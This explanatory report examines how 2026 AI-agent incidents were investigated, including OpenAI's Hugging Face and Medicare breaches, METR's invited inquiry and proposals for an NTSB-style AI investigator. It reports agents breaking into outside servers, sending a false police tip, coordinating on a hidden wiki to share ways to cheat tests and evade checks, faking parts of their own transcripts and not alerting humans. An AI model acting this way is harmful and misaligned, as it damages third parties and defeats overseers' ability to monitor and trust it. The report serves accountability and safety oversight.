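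The severity threshold also mattered. On October 9 Anthropic disclosed another group of cases that it had found in late September and considered less serious, some of them on US federal, state and local government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands there. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on random web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. Anthropic thought the model had been composing sample text and had not intended to deceive, and it rated the real-world impact of these cases minimal. The police department called the two-month delay "unacceptable".

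These cases are consistent with the September statement, since Anthropic had claimed only that it found nothing else as bad, but Anthropic itself had decided what counted as bad. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, gave a similarly narrow answer in Sydney on October 6, when he told the inquiry that the company had looked for unauthorised use of Australian government systems and found none. Anthropic already knew about the American cases by then, and it made them public three days later.

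### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

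OpenAI's security staff had logged the breach by August 12, during a review of what the company described as billions of agent runs. On September 10, they emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. They described a "security vulnerability" and said the model had read parts of program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or credentials, and it offered a briefing.

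The agency caused some of the later delay. Its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. But OpenAI was responsible for the four weeks before the email. In that time it published its long technical report on Hugging Face, while the Australian agency still didn't know it had a vulnerability to fix. Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

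Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at the October hearing. He told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, as Information Age reported, and that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He accepted that neither reason was good enough. OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even with partial information, and the week before it had alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

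Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. That supports the developers' argument, because OpenAI's search found something Services Australia had missed. It also means OpenAI alone decided how long Services Australia stayed uninformed. A developer can have good reasons to check its facts before publishing an explanation, but Services Australia did not need an explanation of the agent's conduct to repair its server.

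### The German wiki

OpenAI did report the Medicare breach to the government, though late. The public first heard from outsiders about the breach of DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers. On September 4, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over the site. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the agents made more than 15,000 edits from late May onwards, some under names such as "OpenAIResearcher", and used the wiki to swap advice on cheating in tests and hiding what they did. Outside researchers had found the activity in August. They could see only the posts, and wrote that the agents' chains of thought would probably reveal much more about motive.

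According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack. Four people told Reuters that some investigators wanted to look more closely at a wider pattern of such activity, but that other employees, including legal advisers, opposed it. ETV Bharat's *Rogue OpenAI Agents Turn German Website Into Message Board For Other Bots* (2026) reports both the allegation and OpenAI's denial. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had acted in good faith with outside experts and that claims its legal team had discouraged an investigation were false. The dispute remains open because the sources are anonymous and the internal records are unpublished.

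OpenAI also said that the wiki activity did not belong in the report because it was unconnected to the Hugging Face breach. That is a fair description of the report's subject, but OpenAI did not apply the limit strictly, since its August report covered the repository that unrelated agents had created on Hugging Face in May. The wiki belonged to a different victim, but the activity there was more relevant than the repository, because the agents were using an improvised message board to share ways to cheat.

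After Reuters reported the incident, OpenAI confirmed it. Nolan (2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*) reports that the company regarded the incident as similar to misalignment it had already disclosed and argued in its defence that the industry had no standard for reporting such events. OpenAI did not say when it had found out about the incident. It said it was "past time" to define standards and promised a framework within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

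The point about standards has some merit. No US law required disclosure. The EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web noted that a wiki full of agents does not fit neatly into either category. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. But the lack of a standard does not explain silence very well, because Anthropic had published its July incidents within a week of finding them, though no US law required it to. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

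Members of the European Parliament responded to the wiki report by calling on the EU's AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies self-report, according to Benton's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026). Volunteers kept searching. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that by September 10 they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. The volunteers can read the posts but usually cannot tell which company's agents wrote them. A developer could settle many of these cases by searching its own transcripts for the sites' addresses.

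### Conflicts of interest and the choices they can affect

A developer's interests can affect an inquiry even if it falsifies nothing. Staff have to decide what to search for, how far back to go, what to call the result and when to release it. Each decision usually has several defensible answers, and some harm the company less than others.

| Interest | Choice most exposed | How it could affect the choice |
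|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Search terms | Courts can demand what staff find and write down, so lawyers may prefer a narrow search. |
| A planned share sale | Timing of release | Bad news before the sale can lower the price. Hiding it can bring claims from investors afterwards. |
| Regulation | The label | "Misconfiguration" suggests better-sealed tests. "Misalignment" suggests limits on the models themselves. |
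| Reputation | Timing and the label | The first account gets the most attention, and a second scandal does more damage during the first. |
| Staff careers | Dates in scope and search terms | People who approved a test or dismissed an alert may help to decide how far back the inquiry goes. |

The public evidence for these effects in 2026 is strongest for reputation and timing, where Reuters' sources directly linked OpenAI's silence about the wiki to the Hugging Face fallout. On liability, there is an allegation and a flat denial. The Business Times mentioned in an August article on OpenAI's revenue that the company was heading for a stock-market listing, but no public evidence connects the listing to any delay. On careers, OpenAI decided to review its staff's responses separately, which may have been a sensible division of work but also kept the most personal questions out of the August report.

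Anthropic's change of label is harder to interpret. "Operational failure" was the more comfortable finding in July. The company says it reached that finding because it hurried to disclose, which is plausible given that it published six days after identifying the incidents. Anthropic probably would not have reversed the finding in September if self-interest had governed the whole inquiry, but it knew by then that METR would see the same transcripts. Anthropic also favours a coordinated slowdown in frontier AI, and its September report cites the difficulty of testing models as a reason for one, so a finding of misalignment was not wholly against its interests.

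The range of dates under review is the least visible of these choices. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. If an agent broke into a server in October 2025 and the owner never noticed, the review will not find the break-in.

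## The case for outside investigators invited by the developer

Anthropic found the gap in its first search while gathering transcripts for METR to read. Supporters of invited investigations want that kind of check after every serious incident, with people who did not build the model, run the test or answer the alerts reading the raw records and publishing their own conclusions. The developer has to agree to this, so the terms it sets matter as much as the investigators' skill.

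### Why invite anyone

METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and had staff working in OpenAI's offices that evening. Alabama's attorney general, who has legal powers they lack, issued his subpoena about four weeks later. OpenAI was still investigating when the outsiders arrived, so the outsiders could question researchers working on the incident and ask for data that nobody had yet collected. METR and Redwood think outsiders are most valuable at this early stage, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

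A company may also give an invited investigator material that it would resist giving to an opponent. OpenAI let the team read complete transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, which developers often hide even from paying customers. The team then published its own interpretation, concluding that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both given a different motive, and this disagreement is the best evidence that an invited investigator can reach an independent judgement.

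METR had prepared for such an invitation. *Updates*, METR's list of publications, includes a July 28 post on how outside researchers could investigate a model's tendencies after an incident. The post covers the questions to answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings. Readers could therefore compare the terms METR accepted a day later with its own public standard.

### Six days at OpenAI

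The team was Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. OpenAI first offered two days, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. It then invited them back for August 5 and 6 and again for August 15 and 16. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth over the three visits.

METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. The gift looks less compromising than one might expect from its size, because the team spent the credits on reading OpenAI's transcripts and METR does not depend on such support. It runs on donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six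 months.

But the credits gave OpenAI practical control. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the pace of the inquiry depended on how fast OpenAI let them run its model. The limit was 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit, 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. OpenAI also had to switch off the model's cyber safeguards for the team because they had interfered with analysing an attack.

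The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They asked for data, and OpenAI decided what it could supply. The transcripts, for example, had no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available, so the team estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. METR also does not know why many of the agents, including the ones that had coordinated the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, though an investigator with the server records might have found out.

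The most serious limit was that the team could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Restricting a model that has broken into other companies' computers makes obvious sense for safety, but it also ruled out re-running the model with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. METR's account of motive therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did. The account is well documented, but nobody outside OpenAI has tested it by experiment. OpenAI has not said that it deleted the model, so a later investigator could still ask to run it.

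### The questions OpenAI left out

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. It told the team that a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory on June 26 and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. METR found support for the second date in the transcripts, and Hugging Face also reports cutting off the agents that day. Checking the first date was out of scope. Nearly all the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The dates excluded the message boards that agents had built during training since May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI.

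Within those dates the team had seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

The first six resemble questions in METR's July 28 post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Three other subjects from the post are missing: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected. The parties also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

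Every question on the list is about the models or the test, and none is about decisions by OpenAI's staff, such as the advice on June 27 that the run did not need to stop. The question that OpenAI added produced a useful answer. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break in the intended way, and METR found that impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating. But that question also directs attention to a faulty test, whereas the missing question about training would have directed it to OpenAI's choices. OpenAI discussed training in its own report, but no outsider has checked what it wrote.

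The limits on scope kept the team from pursuing at least two leads. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why so many agents accepted assignments from strangers on the message board. Several researchers also said that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. With a mandate to look for a wider pattern, the investigators would have had a reason to ask where these boards were, and they might have learned of the German wiki, which Reuters reported nine days after METR published.

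On the second question, the team learned something OpenAI had not published. METR reports that the instructions told each agent to use only one specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. This makes it harder to argue that the agents misunderstood the exercise, although METR does not say in its short answer whether the unpublished prompt mentioned the internet or other companies' computers.

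### How two more visits changed the findings

If OpenAI had kept to its original two-day plan, METR would have published a much weaker report. The team began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. OpenAI added roughly 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries at the team's request, but the entries arrived late on the last day. OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. The investigators could not tell how much activity this search had missed, and they wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

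On August 3 the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal to collect a fuller set of data. They offered to go ahead without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted that offer because assembling the fuller set would take substantially longer.

During the second visit the team measured the gap in its transcripts. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found the agents behind only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. So for most of the first four days the team had been studying a minority of the attack, selected by the company it was investigating.

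OpenAI reported its result on August 12 and offered a third visit. It supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It chose them with a simple search for the message board's address, similar to a method the investigators had outlined. The investigators repeated their test on 100 randomly chosen messages and traced 93 of them to the exact action that produced each one. METR estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts contains a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

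The larger set changed the investigators' account of events as well as their figures. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. They had also mistaken "PHASEONE", a word that recurs in the messages, for a stage of a joint project. It was part of the name of the agent that assigned much of the work. They also did not yet know that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

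METR credits OpenAI's willingness to share more data, which nothing forced it to do. The investigators' candour about what they hadn't seen probably helped. A report stating that the investigators had seen less than a third of the evidence would have done little for OpenAI's reputation, so each gap they admitted gave the company a reason to fill it. A developer has this incentive only when outsiders can measure a gap and are free to publish it.

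Even the third visit was short for the amount of material. The team used AI agents to run twelve searches across all the transcripts, but did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from several of them, including the search on how agents evaded security checks.

### Redaction and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed from the start that the team could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. The team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also cut several quantities, the method behind one estimate, and details of how the main model was trained and used.

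METR addresses this problem with a "redaction summary statement" at the top of the report, where it states that, except where noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, carries a similar statement. Readers still have to trust METR's view of what is important. But the statement discourages developers from suppressing major findings, because METR would then have to change the wording, and readers would know that something was missing even if they could not tell what.

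The statement covers deletions, but OpenAI also influenced the text through comments, which it sent on four occasions between August 2 and August 24. The team responded with corrections and changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In the four-company pilot, according to the announcement reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, participants could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed "but had no editorial control". The investigators may have been equally free to reject OpenAI's comments in August. But they had a reason to be accommodating, because they knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They wrote in a footnote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process".

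METR stands by its substantive claims, and an investigator who admits to this pressure is more credible than one who denies it. But readers still cannot tell which judgement calls the pressure affected. In May, METR (2026) handled a similar difficulty more openly by publishing both its original and its updated review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, each with an appendix on the differences between them. Publishing the August drafts in the same way would show what OpenAI's comments changed, though OpenAI would first have to redact those drafts too.

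METR keeps some of its work secret. In a February post on confidential information, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with developers as well as technical details. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are studying, and they use a codename for it. Rules like these help persuade developers to grant access. They could also prevent the public from learning that a developer had turned investigators away or stopped an inquiry partway through.

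### What critics dispute

Critics of the August investigation mostly praise the three researchers but object to the terms. They think three people and six days were not nearly enough for an incident in which agents took administrator control of a company's internal service, and see no good reason to exclude the earlier and later break-ins. Several also object that the team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the evidence.

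Critics also make a more basic objection to the word "independent". OpenAI could redact the report, and it could also withhold future invitations, free credits or increases in speed. In their view, it received public credit for an outside inquiry without submitting to one. Some critics want developers to accept the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, routinely has. If developers refuse, these critics want legislation.

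One critic argued that the researchers should have withdrawn publicly when they realised how much lay outside their remit, because their names made a restricted inquiry look complete. Defenders reply that OpenAI twice gave the team more than it had first offered, and that a limited outside report is much better than the company's account alone. METR also stated the exclusions prominently, so a careful reader can see what the report does not cover.

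Withdrawing would have worked only if OpenAI needed METR's report badly enough. No US law required OpenAI to admit outside investigators, and it was already writing its own account, so it could probably have published without METR. The public would then have had the simpler story about stolen answers and no outside estimate of the number of agents. Refusing bad terms makes more sense for investigators as a group, if they can agree on minimum conditions, than for a single team in the middle of an incident.

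Several of the surviving findings reflect badly on OpenAI's models, which is some evidence that the company's influence was limited. Over 90% of the agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was happening, and none did. A developer determined to soften the report would have started with results like these. The terms seem to have done more damage by preventing questions than by distorting the answers, although only someone who has seen the drafts could rule out distortion.

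### Anthropic's agreement with METR

On August 31 Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its models' break-ins, and in September it announced the signed agreement. The terms it described are much broader than OpenAI's. METR has eight weeks at first, compared with the two days OpenAI originally offered, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it can look for the wider pattern that OpenAI's terms excluded. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR.

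METR will examine all four incidents. The January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 may be the most revealing test of the arrangement, because Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment of it when it announced the agreement. METR may therefore reach conclusions about it before Anthropic does. METR's work on the other three is closer to an audit, because Anthropic had found them almost seven weeks earlier and had already published two explanations.

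In its announcement, Anthropic did not say who may redact the report, whether METR can run the models, or which questions the two sides agreed on, all of which mattered at OpenAI. Staff may tell METR secrets, but this permission does not let METR publish them. Extending the work beyond eight weeks requires both parties to agree, so Anthropic could withdraw its promise of unlimited time.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement on September 9, they ended in early November. METR's home page features the Hugging Face investigation and an October assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but no report on the four break-ins. METR's list of publications, which runs to November 5, also contains no findings on them, but this is weak evidence because the list omits the Hugging Face investigation too.

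### Investigators who are already inside

Both agreements began after the developer had decided to disclose an incident. Outsiders invited at that point cannot help with incidents the developer does not disclose. They also lose time learning the basics. The August team spent much of its second visit finding out how OpenAI had assembled the data. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who routinely work inside a developer, could reduce both problems. They would already know the logs and the staff when something went wrong, and they might notice an incident, such as a German wiki full of agents, before a journalist did.

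METR's tests of monitoring systems are a limited version of an investigation by invited outsiders. In March, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR publicly reported that both exercises had found new vulnerabilities. This suggests that developers will give outsiders access to sensitive systems when there is no emergency, and will tolerate some bad news as a result.

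Three weeks of testing one system gives an evaluator much less access than a standing right to inspect the developer's work. An evaluator who can read only what the developer assigns may never learn of an undisclosed incident, even while working in the same office. A permanent post also increases the pressure that METR described in its footnote, because the evaluator could lose a continuing relationship and not just the chance of another visit. The post would offer more protection if the developer could not end it early and if the evaluator could announce that the developer had refused a request for records.

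The two incident agreements already differ on several of these powers, though Anthropic has published fewer of its terms.

| Term | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI chose the dates. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. | The agreement covers four incidents and allows METR to read transcripts from other periods. Anthropic has not published a list of questions. |
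| Who selects the data? | OpenAI, at first by searching for signs of intrusion. For the last visit it used a search similar to one METR had outlined. | Anthropic began assembling transcripts for METR in August. It has not said whether METR can search for others itself. |
| Who can run the model? | Nobody on the team could run the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. | Not announced. Anthropic has re-run its models in its own investigation. |
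| Who can redact? | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms. METR could state whether important material was missing. | Not announced. Staff may share confidential information with METR, which does not settle what METR may print. |
| Who can end the work? | OpenAI controlled entry to its offices, and each return visit needed a new invitation. | The first period lasts eight weeks. Either side can decline to extend it. |

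## The case for a public investigator with power to demand evidence

METR can report that a developer refused it a record, but it cannot force the developer to hand it over. Supporters of a public investigator want an agency with that power. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI made this case in the Guardian in September 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes them at length. They wrote that several attorneys general had shown an interest in the attack on Hugging Face, but that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

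Arnold and Llerena propose a federal agency that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. OpenAI could then no longer decide when METR's visit ended. Under their proposal, the agency could open an inquiry only when clear triggers were met and would have to keep to the incident, and the law would protect some confidential information.

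### How the US investigates a plane crash

Advocates of a public investigator take as their model the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. After a crash, federal rules require the airline to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. NTSB staff can enter premises, test parts and issue subpoenas. Their inquiry has priority over those of other federal agencies unless the crash looks like a crime.

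NTSB investigators work in groups, and each group writes a factual report that goes into a public docket. Companies involved in the accident may check these reports for accuracy. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the companies take no part in the analysis but can submit their own proposed findings, which also go into the docket. Anyone can therefore compare the manufacturer's preferred explanation with the official one. By contrast, readers haven't seen METR's August drafts or OpenAI's comments on them.

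The five board members vote on the probable cause at a public meeting. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process* says that investigations aim to find causes and prevent repeats, not to determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. A federal statute supports this by barring the board's report from evidence in damages suits. Victims can still use the factual reports, but they have to prove the cause themselves. This resembles the "blameless postmortem" that Anthropic invoked in July, except that the company under investigation doesn't choose what the report contains.

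Congress also separated the investigator from the regulator. Until 1974 the NTSB was attached to the Department of Transportation, whose rules and oversight might be among the causes of a crash. The Congressional Research Service (2006) credits the separation with letting the NTSB criticise the department without an apparent conflict of interest. The NTSB used that freedom after a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the board faulted the Army, the placement of a helicopter route, and the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to act on earlier recommendations. In February 2026 the NTSB told a House committee that it could not support an aviation safety bill because it did not fully address the board's findings.

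But the board can only make recommendations. It issued 50 after the collision and depends on the agencies it criticised to carry them out.

### Manufacturers as parties

The NTSB has about 400 staff and cannot employ an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it invites the companies whose products or employees were involved in an accident to supply technical specialists for the fact-finding phase. Participants in an inquiry are called parties. The law makes the Federal Aviation Administration a party to every aviation inquiry (NTSB, 2024), and the NTSB chooses the others.

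The terms favour the investigator. The NTSB says participation is "a privilege and confers no rights". Party members report to the agency's staff and sign a form promising that, in later lawsuits, their company will not claim legal privilege over information it received through the inquiry. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part. In OpenAI's investigation, by contrast, the company brought in CrowdStrike partly to assist its outside lawyers.

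The system's best-known failure came after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York in 1996, killing 230 people. Investigators suspected that vapour in the centre fuel tank had ignited. Boeing, a party to the inquiry, told them it had no studies proving or disproving the theory. It later emerged that Boeing had withheld a study of that hazard in military versions of the 747.

Jim Hall, then the NTSB's chairman, commissioned an independent review from the research organisation RAND. Salon (1999) described the dispute. Defenders said that because every party had a conflict of interest, the conflicts balanced one another. Critics said the NTSB did not press companies hard enough for information that could implicate them. Lawyers for victims' families objected that the families were excluded entirely.

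RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) mostly sided with the defenders. It concluded that the party process works well in most circumstances, despite "inherent conflicts of interest" that may damage an investigation or appear to, and recommended strengthening the process rather than abolishing it. It also found shortages of training, equipment and facilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Safety Investigators Overburdened, Study Finds* (1999) reported the study's warning about overreliance on aircraft builders and its finding that staff were close to breaking point. These two problems probably reinforce each other, because overstretched investigators have to rely more on the manufacturer's experts.

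The TWA case also shows a limit of subpoenas. An investigator can demand a study only if they know or suspect that it exists, and the company's engineers are usually best placed to tell them.

Conflicts of interest would balance less well in many AI incidents than in air crashes. After a crash, the airline, the airframe maker, the engine maker and the pilots' union all have technical staff and reasons to contradict one another. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had built the models, run the test, hosted the service through which the agents escaped and kept the transcripts. Hugging Face would have been the only other party with substantial evidence of its own. The invented blackout is closer to an air crash, because the developer and the power company could contradict each other. Where no other party can challenge the developer, an AI board could recruit engineers from rival developers, but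 the rivals would have their own interest in the finding.

### What would have to change for AI

The public would learn of an airliner crash without a reporting law, but an AI incident may be visible only to the developer. Sometimes even the developer misses it at first, as when Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in by Opus 4.6. An accident board for AI would therefore need a steady supply of reports, including some on cases in which nothing serious happened.

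Preservation would have to start earlier than it does after a crash. Police can fence off wreckage, but a developer's staff can delete logs from anywhere, and an automatic retention limit can delete them without anyone deciding to. Suppose a customer's agent causes harm, the developer learns of it two weeks later, and the law then gives the developer 15 days to report. If the developer stores transcripts for 30 days, as Anthropic did by default in 2025, it may be about to lose the record by the time officials hear of the incident. The duty to save evidence therefore has to begin when the developer learns of the incident and bind deployers and cloud hosts as well.

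Some of the work is easier because a model's weights can be copied. Testing a damaged engine part may destroy the only original, whereas investigators can seal one copy of the weights and experiment on another. If somebody saves the old version first, the developer can also repair the model that customers use without destroying evidence. A public investigator could have ordered OpenAI to run its main attacking model, which METR could not use, in a sealed environment.

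Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the whole model. The agency's staff could avoid moving the weights or the transcripts by running their own searches on the developer's machines and keeping a sealed copy of the results, but they would still rely on the developer's systems to return every match.

Aviation regulators specify in advance what a flight recorder has to store. No comparable standard governs AI agents, and OpenAI's transcripts lacked even the times of individual actions. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that a draft of the EU's code of practice asked companies for a root-cause analysis, but that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to use. If poor logs hampered an inquiry, an accident board could recommend a logging standard, but a regulator would have to impose it.

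### The law in late 2026

No law in force in late 2026 creates an NTSB for AI. Several give officials parts of its powers, and most concentrate on reporting.

| Law | Who reports, and how soon | What officials can demand | What the public sees | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 55, 91 and 92 (the most powerful general-purpose models) | The model's provider, "without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office | Documents, further information, and access to the model, including source code | Nothing by default | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
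| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems; main duties delayed) | The system's provider, within 15 days, or 10 after a death and 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Documents and training data, and source code in limited cases | Nothing by default | Set by member states |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The report itself; the receiving office gets no power to inspect | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the attorney general |
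| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred | Mainly reports and safety documents | A yearly report by a new state office | Up to $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under Article 91 it can demand any information it needs to assess whether a developer of general-purpose models is complying with the Act. If that information isn't enough, or if the Commission suspects a risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Of the powers in the table, this is the closest to compulsory white-box access. But it is meant for supervising models, so an investigator who wants the transcripts from a single incident has to present them as evidence about compliance or a wider risk.

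Timing and scope limited these powers in the Hugging Face case. The Commission could not begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI announced its role. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The main attacking model was an internal prototype, so OpenAI could argue that the test fell outside the Act. That argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a minor part, if OpenAI had already released it in Europe.

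Article 73 contains the rule closest to a requirement to preserve a crash site. After a serious incident, the provider must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authorities. Once it has done so, it can make the changes without permission, so an authority that wants the original state preserved has to react quickly.

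The rule also applies only to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, which may or may not cover the blackout's maintenance scheduler. In July 2026 the EU delayed the main duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. The delay also affects the duty of providers and deployers of these systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which would have partly addressed the deletion problem.

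Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code and to request only strictly necessary data. The Act has no equivalent of the NTSB's public docket. European authorities could therefore investigate a catastrophe thoroughly and still give the public little more than a summary.

### How the Hugging Face attack escaped California's law

California's AI law, SB 53, had been in force for more than six months when agents from San Francisco-based OpenAI attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack. According to KQED, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even when a developer must report an incident, the report goes to the Governor's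 Office of Emergency Services, not the public. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

The statute is somewhat broader than KQED's summary. Three of its four kinds of incident require death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this fourth kind, and only to tests designed to elicit that deception.

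OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. A month after KQED's article, METR reported that agents had falsified parts of their own records. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successfully faked tool calls, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*, although METR called the faking small-scale. A regulator could argue that this met the fourth definition. OpenAI could reply that the agents were deceiving a scorer, not their developer, and that small-scale faking shows little about catastrophe. But OpenAI would make the first judgement, and California's emergency office would not have the transcripts it needed to disagree.

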